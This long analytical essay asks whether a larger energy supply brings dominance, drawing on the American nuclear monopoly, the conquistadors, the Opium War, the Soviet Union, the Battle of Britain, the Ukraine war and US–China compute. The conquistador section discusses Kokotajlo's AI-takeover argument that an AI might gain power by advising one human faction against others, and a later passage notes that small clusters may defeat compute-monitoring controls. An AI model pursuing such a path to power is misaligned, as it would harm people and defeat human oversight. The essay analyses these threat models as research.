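At the end of the war, the United States came closer to testing the sufficiency claim than any other state has. At its wartime peak it used about a third of the world's energy, by Fix's estimate on Economics from the Top Down, and had about 6 percent of the world's people. Its CINC, the average of its world shares in six measures of strength, reached about 0.38 in 1945, the highest of any state since 1816. It also had the strongest navy and air force and, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, the only atomic weapons.

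The CINC score partly reflects temporary conditions, because Germany and Japan were devastated and the United States had about 12 million people in uniform. A third of the world's energy may also have been too small a lead to test the sufficiency claim.

### How much energy the bomb took

The atomic bomb may owe less to the American energy lead than it appears to. In *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, the physicist Cameron Reed used the project's electricity records to show that the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took about 0.9 percent of the electricity generated in the United States at the August 1945 peak. Kenneth Nichols, an engineer officer who helped run the project, had written that they used a seventh. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the regional power company's output.

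Most of the electricity went to Y-12, a plant that used magnets to separate the rare type of uranium that can sustain an explosion from the common type. By the end of July 1945, Y-12 had used 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours, about 100 times the energy that the Hiroshima bomb released. By contrast, the first hydrogen bomb, tested in 1952, released about 12 billion kilowatt-hours, more than seven times the Y-12 total.

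The Hiroshima bomb was so powerful because it packed its energy into a small space and released it almost instantly. It weighed about 4.4 tons and exploded with the force of roughly 15,000 tons of TNT. A single aircraft destroyed between four and five square miles of Hiroshima, whereas about 300 aircraft had dropped 1,667 tons of incendiaries on Tokyo on the night of 9 March 1945 and burned out 15 square miles.

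A country could build an atomic bomb with far less energy than America had. Y-12's total electricity consumption was equal to about 4 percent of what the Soviet Union generated in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, which did not require a plant like Y-12. When the Soviets ended the American nuclear monopoly in 1949, they were producing about half as much coal as the United States and about an eighth as much oil. Spies inside the American project had helped them. Knowledge and organisation had been scarcer than energy, and the Soviets acquired both within four years.

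### What the United States could not do

For most of its nuclear monopoly, the United States had too few bombs to defeat a country the size of the Soviet Union. It had nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948. In 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them, and a team of 39 needed about two days to assemble each bomb. The bombers also needed bases in Britain or elsewhere to reach most Soviet cities.

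In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the bombing would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. They did not expect it alone to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop its army from advancing quickly into western Europe and the Middle East. The United States would then have had to free its allies and occupy the largest country in the world.

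These were forecasts, made while the services were competing for money and missions. But the committee's doubts were reasonable, because Germany had kept fighting as it lost most of its fuel and many of its cities, until armies occupied it from both sides.

### What the United States did not want to do

Some people did want to use the monopoly. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued after the war that the United States should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, thought a truly realistic country would destroy any unfriendly power's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. In 1947 the political writer James Burnham called for an American-led world order that would keep the bomb out of other hands.

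Their main argument was that the monopoly would end, and that a later war between two atomic powers would be far worse than a confrontation while only one side had the bomb. Russell expected the Soviets to give in, so he thought the United States would probably not have to carry out the threat. If he was wrong, the United States would have had to start the war or show that it was bluffing.

In September 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson warned President Truman against negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip". He thought it would deepen Soviet distrust and drive the Soviets to build their own bomb faster. In 1946, Truman's government offered to put atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviets refused, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. Opponents of preventive war argued that killing millions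 of people to prevent a possible future war was indefensible, and Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950.

Public opinion also favored demobilization. In January 1946 thousands of American soldiers overseas demonstrated to be sent home, and by mid-1947 the armed forces had shrunk from 12 million to about 1.5 million. American officials also thought they had more time before the Soviets built a bomb. In July 1949, weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

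Some of the inability resulted from American choices. In August 1945 Groves expected to have about three new bombs a month that autumn. At that rate, the United States would have had more than 60 by mid-1947 instead of 13. It let production slow down, just as it demobilized its army. But more bombs would not have solved the whole problem. By mid-1949 the United States had about 170, more than required by the plan Harmon's committee reviewed, and the officers still did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender.

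The events of 1945 to 1949 therefore show that such a lead does not automatically bring domination. They leave open whether a country could have succeeded if it had kept its 12 million troops, built bombs as fast as it could and been willing to kill on that scale. No government tried, and the Harmon report covers only an attack from the air.

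## Histories where organisation or information beat a larger energy supply

American leaders in 1945 had a large energy lead but never learned how much they could achieve with it. Other actors have fought opponents that had far more energy, and some won. The five cases below range from a conquest by a few hundred men to an ongoing war.

### Cortés and Pizarro

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. In August 1521 he and his allies captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, which had over 200,000 inhabitants when he first saw it. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, kidnapped the emperor Atahualpa at their first meeting, and held the capital, Cuzco, a year later.

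Assuming that each person consumed 100 watts and each horse about 1,000, Cortés's party consumed roughly 63 kilowatts in food and fodder. If the Aztec Empire had five million people, they consumed 500 megawatts in food alone, about 8,000 times as much.

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo used these conquests to answer arguments like Christiano's that a small project must outgrow the rest of the world before it can take over. His AI Impacts essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* adds a third case. Between 1506 and 1513 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against enemies with more cannons than he had. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with only slightly better technology and diplomacy can occasionally conquer a large region, even if it knows little about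 the place and its own leaders are fighting one another. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him.

Kokotajlo doubts that equipment explains much. He thinks 500 local warriors would not have conquered Mexico even if Cortés had given them his weapons and trained them. That is a guess, but he has better evidence for his alternative explanation, that the Europeans had more experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent decades building forts along the African coast, and Pizarro's plan closely resembled what Cortés had done.

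In the comments, Matthew Barnett objected that disease explained most of the Spaniards' success. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir a few years before Pizarro arrived, which set off a civil war. In Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases, Europeans conquered little until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo replied that even if disease removed 90 percent of an empire's strength, an empire that had been 10,000 times as strong as the Spaniards would still be 1,000 times as strong. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90 percent of its people keeps much less than a tenth of its power, because nobody is left to pass on orders.

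The timing of the epidemics supports Kokotajlo's argument in Mexico and Barnett's in Peru. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520, after Cortés had ruled through the captive emperor Moctezuma for months and found his main allies. It then killed Moctezuma's successor and weakened the city before the final siege. In Peru, the epidemic and the civil war came before Pizarro's conquest, so nobody can know how he would have fared against a united empire. Kokotajlo at one point limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew that limit after reading three long histories.

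The other objection is that Cortés relied on allies. "It was always about Cortés building alliances," the archaeologist David Carballo says in Discover Magazine's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*. Cortés entered Tlaxcala, an independent state at war with the Aztecs, in early September 1519, according to an article by Oxford University Press (2021). The Tlaxcalans fought him before joining him. The historian Matthew Restall calls it a myth that 500 Spaniards toppled the empire, and Oxford University Press notes that tens of thousands of Mesoamericans took part as guides, warriors and translators.

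By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés began the final siege with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The two armies may therefore have been about equal in numbers, and in food energy too. The siege itself doesn't contradict the ranking claim. It is more surprising that Cortés, who had brought 500 soldiers, was directing an army that size.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argues that a military takeover is a process of convincing people to obey you, and treats recruitment as the advantage itself. A conqueror can start small, because each victory brings allies for the next battle. A commenter on the talk countered that the peoples of Mexico were already looking for allies against each other. On that reading, the Tlaxcalans were using Cortés, and any useful outsider might have received the same support.

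Both sides were surely using each other, but the Spaniards gained more. The Tlaxcalans supplied much of the army and received favoured status under Spanish rule, while the Spaniards got the empire and soon sent local soldiers against its neighbours. The Spaniards left native lords in place and collected tribute through the existing system, so they could take over the region's resources without first building a state. Within a generation, enough American silver was reaching Europe to raise prices there. Full control took longer, and the last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

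Kokotajlo infers that an AI might come to power by advising one human faction and helping it defeat the others. The Spanish conquests are a weaker precedent where people expect the danger. Atahualpa had never heard of Moctezuma's kidnapping, but anyone guarding against an AI today can read about how both rulers were captured.

Men like these also failed often. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513, and a Chinese fleet drove off the Portuguese at Tunmen in 1521. Kokotajlo defends his choice of cases by pointing out that three such conquerors came from one small corner of Europe within a few decades, which is unlikely to be luck. He is probably right that the Spanish and Portuguese had some advantage, but that leaves open how often it was enough.

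### The First Opium War

Britain defeated China in the First Opium War, although China in 1840 had more than three and a half times Britain's energy supply, an economy more than twice as large, and an army of 800,000. Britain landed about 7,000 troops at Zhenjiang in July 1842, in the last major battle of the war. Many of them were Indian soldiers of the East India Company, so Britain was drawing on its earlier conquest of Indian territory.

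At Zhenjiang, the British force of 7,000 faced fewer than 5,000 defenders because the Qing dynasty had scattered its army in garrisons across the empire, where many soldiers worked as police. Reinforcements needed weeks to march to the coast, and the British fleet could sail to another city in the meantime. The emperor also made decisions on bad information, because commanders who had lost battles reported victories.

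Britain's best-known ship in the war, the *Nemesis*, was an iron steamer with engines of 120 horsepower (about 90 kilowatts), as much power as some 1,200 men could deliver by rowing steadily. It drew so little water that it could enter rivers and shallow inlets, and it could move against the wind and tow warships that couldn't.

Even if steamers won the war, this was hardly a victory for a larger energy supply, because they burned very little coal. If the *Nemesis* turned 5 percent of her coal's energy into motion, she burned coal at a rate of 1.8 megawatts, or about six tons a day. A dozen such ships running every day for a year would have used about 26,000 tons, less than a thousandth of what British miners dug. China also mined coal and could easily have spared that much, but it lacked the steam engines to use it.

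That fits Thompson's emphasis on new engines better than it fits a comparison of national totals.

Steam also mattered more in some parts of the war than in others. In July 1840 the guns of sailing warships silenced the defences of Dinghai, on the island of Zhoushan, in nine minutes. British gunnery was good enough to take coastal towns without steam. The campaign of 1842 needed steam because the fleet had to go up the Yangzi against the current. At Zhenjiang it cut the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing, and by the end of August Chinese negotiators had signed a treaty. Steam let a small force get to where it could interrupt the capital's food supply. A fleet that burned ten times as much coal bombarding the coast might have achieved less.

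Britain got Hong Kong, access to five ports and 21 million silver dollars. It did not try to take over the energy that had made China look stronger, and it gained almost none of it. Governing China would have meant collecting taxes from some 400 million people, which 7,000 soldiers could not have done without local partners like those Cortés found.

### The Soviet Union's rising energy use

The Soviet Union broke up even though its energy use had risen relative to America's throughout the Cold War, according to *The Soviet Experiment with Empire*, a 2025 post by Blair Fix on Economics from the Top Down. In 1945 the United States used about 37 percent of the world's energy and the Soviet Union just under 11 percent. The Soviet share reached slightly more than 15 percent in the 1960s and stayed near that level for decades while the American share fell. By the late 1980s the Soviet Union used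 roughly 70 percent as much energy as the United States, up from 30 percent in 1945.

The Soviet Union had less energy and lost, as the ranking claim predicts, but the trend fits poorly with the idea that changes in power follow changes in energy. In 1985, anyone relying on that idea would have predicted further Soviet gains.

Fix had no reliable Soviet energy data for the years before 1985, so he estimated energy use from carbon emissions. He added 26,000 kilocalories per person per day for wood and other biomass, which is Morris's estimate for western Europe around 1400. He then rescaled the series to match the known figure for 1985. The biomass allowance is high for people who had moved into centrally heated apartment blocks. If it is about right for the early years but too high for the later ones, the rescaling understates early Soviet energy use and overstates the speed of the catch-up.

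The usual explanation for the collapse is waste. By one estimate, Soviet industry used about twice the energy and materials of American industry to make half as much. The energy figure looks too high, because American industry used more than a third of America's energy, and twice that would have been nearly all the energy the Soviet Union used. But a cruder comparison also suggests waste. The CIA put Soviet output in the 1980s at about half of America's, which many economists later thought too generous. Since the Soviet economy used 70 percent as much energy as the American economy, it got at most about 70 percent as much output from each unit.

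Fix thinks talk of Soviet inefficiency is overblown. He doubts that Soviet power stations were much less efficient than American ones, and points out that big corporations waste resources too. When a reader recalled buildings in former Soviet countries with the heating on full and the windows open in midwinter, Fix replied that he had done the same in student housing in Canada. But energy from an efficient power station can still be wasted by those who use it. The larger losses probably came after the energy had left the plant, in machines that used too much steel or goods that nobody wanted.

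The Soviet Union used its energy very effectively in one field, nuclear missiles. By the 1970s it had roughly matched the United States despite having a smaller energy supply, because it spent perhaps 15 percent of its output on defence while the Americans spent about 5 or 6 percent. That left less for everything else. When the price of oil, its main export, halved in 1986, the government borrowed heavily. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms then loosened the party's control, and the republics left. The country still had plenty of energy in the ground and no American army had defeated it, so its collapse is evidence that a state can lose its power while its energy supply is intact, though it is weaker evidence that American organisation was the cause.

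The United States did not take over Soviet resources, though it did buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Russian warheads. The diluted uranium supplied about a tenth of American electricity for two decades.

### Air defence and codebreaking

In the summer of 1940 Germany mined far more coal than Britain and had just captured the mines of Belgium and northern France. Britain could import oil by sea and probably had more of it. Germany needed control of the air before it could invade Britain. Its air force had about as many modern single-engined fighters as Britain's, plus a large fleet of bombers.

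Britain's advantage was knowing where the bombers were. About 20 radar stations along the coast detected aircraft over the sea. Operators telephoned their reports to a central room, where staff compared them, discarded duplicates and passed on a single plot. Once the aircraft crossed the coast, some 30,000 volunteers tracked them by eye and ear. Controllers on the ground then directed fighters to the raid by radio.

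Without radar to warn them of raids, the defenders would have needed patrols in the air all day. Keeping 12 fighters over one area for 15 hours takes 120 flights if each fighter can patrol for an hour and a half. If radar lets the same 12 wait on the ground and take off only for raids, three raids take 36 flights. The pilots are also fresher, and the fighters arrive with full tanks.

The information took very little energy to gather. A coastal radar sent out 25 pulses a second, each peaking at about 350 kilowatts but lasting only 20 millionths of a second. Its average output was about 175 watts, less than the power two people get from their food. The station as a whole drew much more, but a single Spitfire's engine delivered over 700 kilowatts.

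In the Battle of Britain, between July and October 1940, Britain lost about 1,000 fighters and Germany about 1,900 aircraft of all types. Radar was only part of the reason Britain won. Britain also built more fighters, the weapon that mattered most, producing more than 4,000 in 1940 while Germany produced fewer than 3,000. The battle is therefore a poor example of information making up for a shortage of machines. Victory allowed Britain to survive but gained it no German territory or fuel.

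Codebreaking is harder to judge, because it affected the whole war. Britain began to read the German navy's Enigma messages regularly in mid-1941 and sent convoys around the waiting submarines. The historian Jürgen Rohwer estimated that this saved roughly 1.5 million tons of shipping in the second half of the year. In February 1942 the Germans added a fourth rotor to the submarines' machines, and the British lost access to their messages for ten months. Sinkings rose sharply, though partly because the submarines had begun attacking ships off the American coast, which were still sailing without escorts.

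Harry Hinsley, who worked at the British codebreaking centre and later wrote the official history of British intelligence, thought codebreaking shortened the war by at least two years and probably by four. He based this mostly on how much later the Allies could have landed in France without it. He admitted he could not say what the Soviet army or the atomic bomb would have done in the meantime. The first bombs were ready by August 1945, so four years seems too long. Clay Blair, a historian of the submarine war, gave codebreaking much less credit. He calculated that over 99 percent of the merchant ships in Atlantic convoys arrived safely, and he thought the German submarines had never come close to winning. By 1943 Allied shipyards were building about four times the tonnage the Allies lost. Given that production, better information saved lives and time but probably did not change who won.

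Information helped less when the side that had it lacked the forces to act on it. In May 1941 the British commander on Crete knew from decrypted messages roughly when and where German paratroopers would land, but he still lost the island. The military historian John Keegan used Crete to argue that knowing an enemy's plans is little help to a force too weak to stop them. At Midway in June 1942, by contrast, American codebreakers identified the target in advance, and the three American carriers waiting for four Japanese ones were a large enough force to use that knowledge.

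The Allies had an advantage in information, but Germany also read Allied codes. Its naval codebreakers followed many convoys until the Allies changed ciphers in June 1943.

### Russia and Ukraine since 2022

Russia used about nine times as much energy as Ukraine in 2021 and had more than three times as many people. It is also one of the world's largest exporters of oil and gas. By late 2026 it still held roughly a fifth of Ukraine, but its advance had almost stopped.

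Cole (2026), in *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted*, reports that the front line changed little between May and November. A Ukrainian operation that began in late May stopped Russia from encircling the fortified cities of the Donetsk region, and Russia lost territory overall in September and October. Grenada Chronicle's *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine* (2026) reports a slight net Russian gain in November, but Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, counts six consecutive Russian net losses up to 30 November, though Ukraine took no ground in the last week. Even a gain of 20 square kilometres would be about 0.003 percent of Ukraine.

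The 68,000 casualties are the Ukrainian General Staff's estimate of Russians killed or seriously wounded, and each side has reason to exaggerate the other's losses. In *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026), ArmyInform, the Ukrainian military's news agency, attributes 302,000 Russian casualties between January and late October to drones. In *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, Powers (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry says it received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025.

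A small attack drone costs a few hundred dollars, and its battery and explosive hold perhaps 10 megajoules. A Russian tank carries about 1,200 litres of diesel, or 43,000 megajoules, so the drone can destroy a vehicle carrying over 4,000 times as much energy. Most drones miss or lose their signal, but a defender can lose many drones for each tank destroyed and still use less energy than the tank carries. Drones also make it hard for either side to gather tanks and troops for an attack without being seen, which reduces the value of having a larger force.

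Long-range drones let Ukraine attack Russia's fuel supply. The Jerusalem Post's *Drone attacks nearly halve Russia's November oil refining, sources say* cites industry sources who told Reuters in mid-November that near-daily strikes had disrupted or halted 15 of Russia's 35 major refineries and cut refining by 45 percent since late October. A refinery that handles 20,000 tons of crude a day processes about 840,000 gigajoules. A drone with 100 litres of petrol and a 50-kilogram warhead carries about 3.5 gigajoules. Even if it takes 100 drones to close the refinery for one day, they keep it from processing 2,400 times as much energy as they carry. Ukraine is attempting what the American air force did to Germany's fuel plants, but without a thousand bombers.

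The 45 percent fall is less impressive than it sounds because it is measured from a high starting point. Ukrainian strikes had eased for about two weeks after President Trump announced an energy ceasefire on 11 October, although neither side acknowledged agreeing to it. Average refining in the first half of November was only 5 to 10 percent below the September and October level.

In the same month, Russia's tax revenue from oil and gas was nearly 45 percent higher than a year earlier because the war in Iran had raised prices, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russia's Oil and Gas Revenue Jumps 45% in November* (2026). Oil and gas taxes make up a fifth of the state's income. An exporter can lose refineries and still earn more, at least while it can get its crude to a port, but Ukraine is hitting the ports as well.

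Ukraine has fought with European and American weapons, money and intelligence, so it is misleading to compare only Russia's energy supply with Ukraine's, at nine to one. The European Union alone uses about twice as much energy as Russia, and if its whole supply counted, Ukraine would be on the larger side. But only a small part of that supply has gone into the war, and it is hard to decide how much to count, as it is with any coalition.

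Drones have not remained a Ukrainian advantage either. Russia builds them in large numbers, has attacked Ukraine's power stations since October 2022, and struck Kyiv every day in the week before 5 December 2026 (Fenbert, 2026, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*). The last round of peace talks ended on 11 November without a breakthrough or a date for the next round. *Ukraine's president is ready to freeze the war where it stands* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Volodymyr Zelensky was ready to freeze the war at the current line. That would leave Russia with most of what it has taken. Ukraine has so far denied Russia, a much larger energy user, the victory it wanted, but has not been able to drive it out.

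### What the winners had in common

These actors did well without exceeding any physical limit, either because the larger side could not bring most of its energy to the fight or because they found a few places where they could redirect or interrupt it. Pizarro seized an emperor whose subjects kept obeying him. The British blocked a canal. Ukraine sends drones to refineries because a great deal of energy passes through each one.

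Most of the gains were limited because interrupting an energy supply is much easier than taking it over. Only the Spaniards turned a tiny supply into a huge one. They found a tribute system that worked without them, allies who wanted the old rulers gone, and opponents who had little time to adapt. Manco Inca's rebels learned to ride captured horses and fire captured guns, but by then the Spaniards held the capital and had plenty of local support. By contrast, Russia needed only months to copy most of what Ukraine did with drones.

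These cases are famous because the side with less energy did well, or because a side with a growing energy supply still failed. The stronger side loses about three wars in ten, so there would be many upsets to choose from even if energy decided most wars. Some losing sides also used the same methods. Polish mathematicians first broke Enigma in 1932, but Germany still conquered Poland in five weeks in 1939. Finland's small army inflicted enormous losses on the Soviet Union in the winter of 1939, but Finland then had to give up about a tenth of its territory. The five cases show that a large energy lead can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

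| Case | Energy on each side | What offset the gap | Loser's resources | Extent of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés and Pizarro | Empires had thousands of times more | Local allies, captured rulers, weapons, disease | Taken over through existing tribute | Rule for about three centuries |
| First Opium War | China had 3.6 times Britain's | Choice of where to fight, guns, steamers | An indemnity and Hong Kong | Trade concessions |
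| Cold War | Soviet use rose from 30 to 70 percent of America's | No gap to offset; America got more from each unit | Some uranium, bought | Soviet break-up, no American rule |
| Britain against Germany, 1940 | Germany had more coal, Britain probably more oil | Radar, organisation, fighter production | None | Survival |
| Ukraine, to December 2026 | Russia had nine times Ukraine's, not counting allies | Drones, foreign support | None | Advance nearly stopped, a fifth of the country still lost |

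## Electricity and computing power in the United States and China today

China generates far more electricity than the United States, but the United States has far more computing power, so their rivalry over AI separates energy from computing power unusually clearly. Its outcome is also still unknown, so nobody can choose this case for its surprising result, as people do with Cortés.

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to Yew and Wen (2026) in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*. That was about a third of the world's electricity and 2.4 times the US total. On average, China generated about 1,210 gigawatts and the United States about 500. In 2000, China generated a third as much as the United States, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper. China plans to add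 another 1,500 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, more than the European Union has installed. Two-thirds of this is to be renewable, and wind and solar plants on average produce far less than their full capacity, so average output will rise by much less than 1,500 gigawatts.

Data centres use a small part of this electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that they used 415 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2024, about 45 percent in the United States and 25 percent in China. These shares were slightly more than 4 percent of American electricity and about 1 percent of Chinese electricity. The figures include the ordinary servers that run websites and store files.

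Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite estimates that in 2025 the United States hosted about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute and China 14 percent, a ratio of slightly more than five to one. In November 2026 the writer Dan Wang put the ratio at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Parrack (2026) puts it at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*. These estimates are rough because companies rarely disclose their chips and Chinese firms use some located abroad. Even at five to one, the United States has about 13 times as much compute per unit of electricity generated as China does.

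### What one gigawatt can do

Electricity runs chips, chips carry out operations, and developers use those operations to train and run models. The compute a data centre delivers is

operations per second = (power / power per chip) × speed per chip × utilisation,

where *utilisation* is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice.

In December 2025 OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on slightly more than 200 megawatts, or about 2 kilowatts per chip. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that cooling and other losses add 15 percent, bringing the total to 2.3 kilowatts per chip. One gigawatt can therefore power about 435,000 of these chips.

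Researchers compare chips by counting *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match their speed. Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 processors each count as about 2.5, so the gigawatt supports nearly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent utilisation, a reasonable figure for training a large model, the site would deliver about 4.3 × 10^20 operations a second. It could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in less than three days.

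If poor software halved the utilisation, the site would lose as much compute as if it lost half its electricity.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, estimated its computing power from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building to work out how much heat it could remove, and so how much power its servers could draw. They excluded one group of buildings because it had too few cooling towers for AI chips. Blurred fan blades in the images showed which of the other buildings were running. They used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside.

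Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger was running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C is about three-quarters as fast as an H100, so the site had about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7 percent of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. The 90 percent range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's compute. They searched for larger sites in China and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

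The site's servers draw 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The table compares a gigawatt of each company's chips, assuming the same allowance for cooling and the same utilisation.

| | Nvidia GB200 | Huawei Ascend, as at Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip, with cooling | 2.3 kW | 1.7 kW |
| Chips per gigawatt | 435,000 | 580,000 |
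| Speed per chip (H100 = 1) | 2.5 | 0.72 |
| H100-equivalents per gigawatt | 1.1 million | 415,000 |
| Time for 10^26 operations | 2.7 days | 7 days |

China generates 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States, but Nvidia's chips get about 2.6 times as much compute from each unit of electricity as Chinese chips do. If both countries devoted the same share of their electricity to chips made by their own companies, they would have almost the same amount of compute.

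China has far too few chips for its electricity to matter. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips and 600,000 of its 910B chips. Even if each drew as much power as the chips at Horinger, together they would need about 2.6 gigawatts, or 0.2 percent of China's average electricity output. All the 910Cs combined would have less compute than Colossus 2.

Cheap electricity helps China use inferior chips. Epoch AI projects that Horinger's power use will double by early 2028 while its compute rises by about three-quarters, so each operation would take more electricity than now. A country with plenty of power can accept this inefficiency, but it still has to make the chips.

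### Why China is short of chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chinese factories have had to use older equipment, which limits how many good chips they make and how fast those chips are. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect China's production of AI chips in 2026 to be 1 to 2 percent of America's. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's total output of compute is about 4 percent of Nvidia's.

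The tightest limit at present is high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and supplies it with data. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the gap to shrink to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. By then, Nvidia should also be getting nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, which would make its total compute output about 100 times Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

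Chinese chips also come with worse software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as unstable and full of bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep choosing Western chips when they can get them. The Huawei column in the table assumes that Huawei's chips reach the same utilisation as Nvidia's, so it is probably too favourable.

Chinese companies have made up part of the shortage with foreign chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If these were all recent models, they would amount to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 20 times the compute at Horinger, though older chips would provide less. Chinese firms also rent chips in foreign data centres. The Russian site ServerNews reported in October (*Китай обходит санкции США через облака*,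 2026) that these rentals gave them access to a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and would give them 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

The American government restricted renting the following month. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced AI chips intended for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American AI companies were also trying to stop Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects these measures, together with action against smuggling, to increase the American lead from between three and six months to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end. The Chinese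 developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses foreign chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

These are forecasts made within weeks of the rule, and the outcome depends heavily on how many licences the government grants and how well it detects Chinese customers who hide behind other firms. Huawei can't quickly fill the gap, because Chinese demand already exceeded its supply in September, when it shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

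American controls on chip exports to China are an example of what Bichler and Nitzan call strategic sabotage, since they widen the American lead without adding to American energy or compute. They depend on other countries, because the most advanced chips come from Taiwanese factories that use Dutch machines. The United States' power over Chinese compute therefore resembles its power over oil in the 1950s, when controlling other countries' supplies mattered more than producing oil at home.

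### From compute to what models can do

A lead in compute does not guarantee better models, because developers differ in how much capability they get from each operation. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent gains in model capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some among the most capable in the world.

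Horinger could perform that many operations in about five weeks, or ten if poor software halved its utilisation. Even 10,000 H100s, which draw about seven megawatts before cooling, could do it in less than ten months. China therefore has more than enough compute to train such a model, if its developers know the methods. backslashN (2026) concluded in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that this was bad news for proposals to control AI by monitoring large clusters, because much smaller ones may be enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that a post by the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish makes this claim only about "most" of the year's Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more.

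Developers also use compute to run many experiments before the final training run and to serve customers after it. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

To measure the contribution of algorithms, researchers have to compare models from different years, which is difficult because developers replace a test once models do well on it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by putting models and tests on a single scale. In their statistical model, the expected score is

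score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the test and *a* is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. If an old model and a new one never took the same test, other models that took tests from both periods connect them. Ho and colleagues could then estimate how much less compute a later model needed to reach a given capability. They found that algorithms became about six times as efficient each year.

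This makes it possible to convert a lead in compute into a lead in time. Suppose two developers use equally good methods, but one has *R* times as much compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year and the smaller developer's compute stays constant, it will match the larger one's present model after

ln *R* / ln *g* years.

Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. If efficiency improves sixfold a year (*g* = 6), the Chinese developer would be about eight months behind. If it improves only threefold, the lag would be 14 months. If each country put all its compute into a single project, the ninefold national lead would produce a lag of about 15 months at the sixfold rate. Wang puts the actual American lead at six to nine months, which is close to the eight-month estimate, but the agreement may be a coincidence.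 Chinese developers shorten the lag by learning from American models and adding compute.

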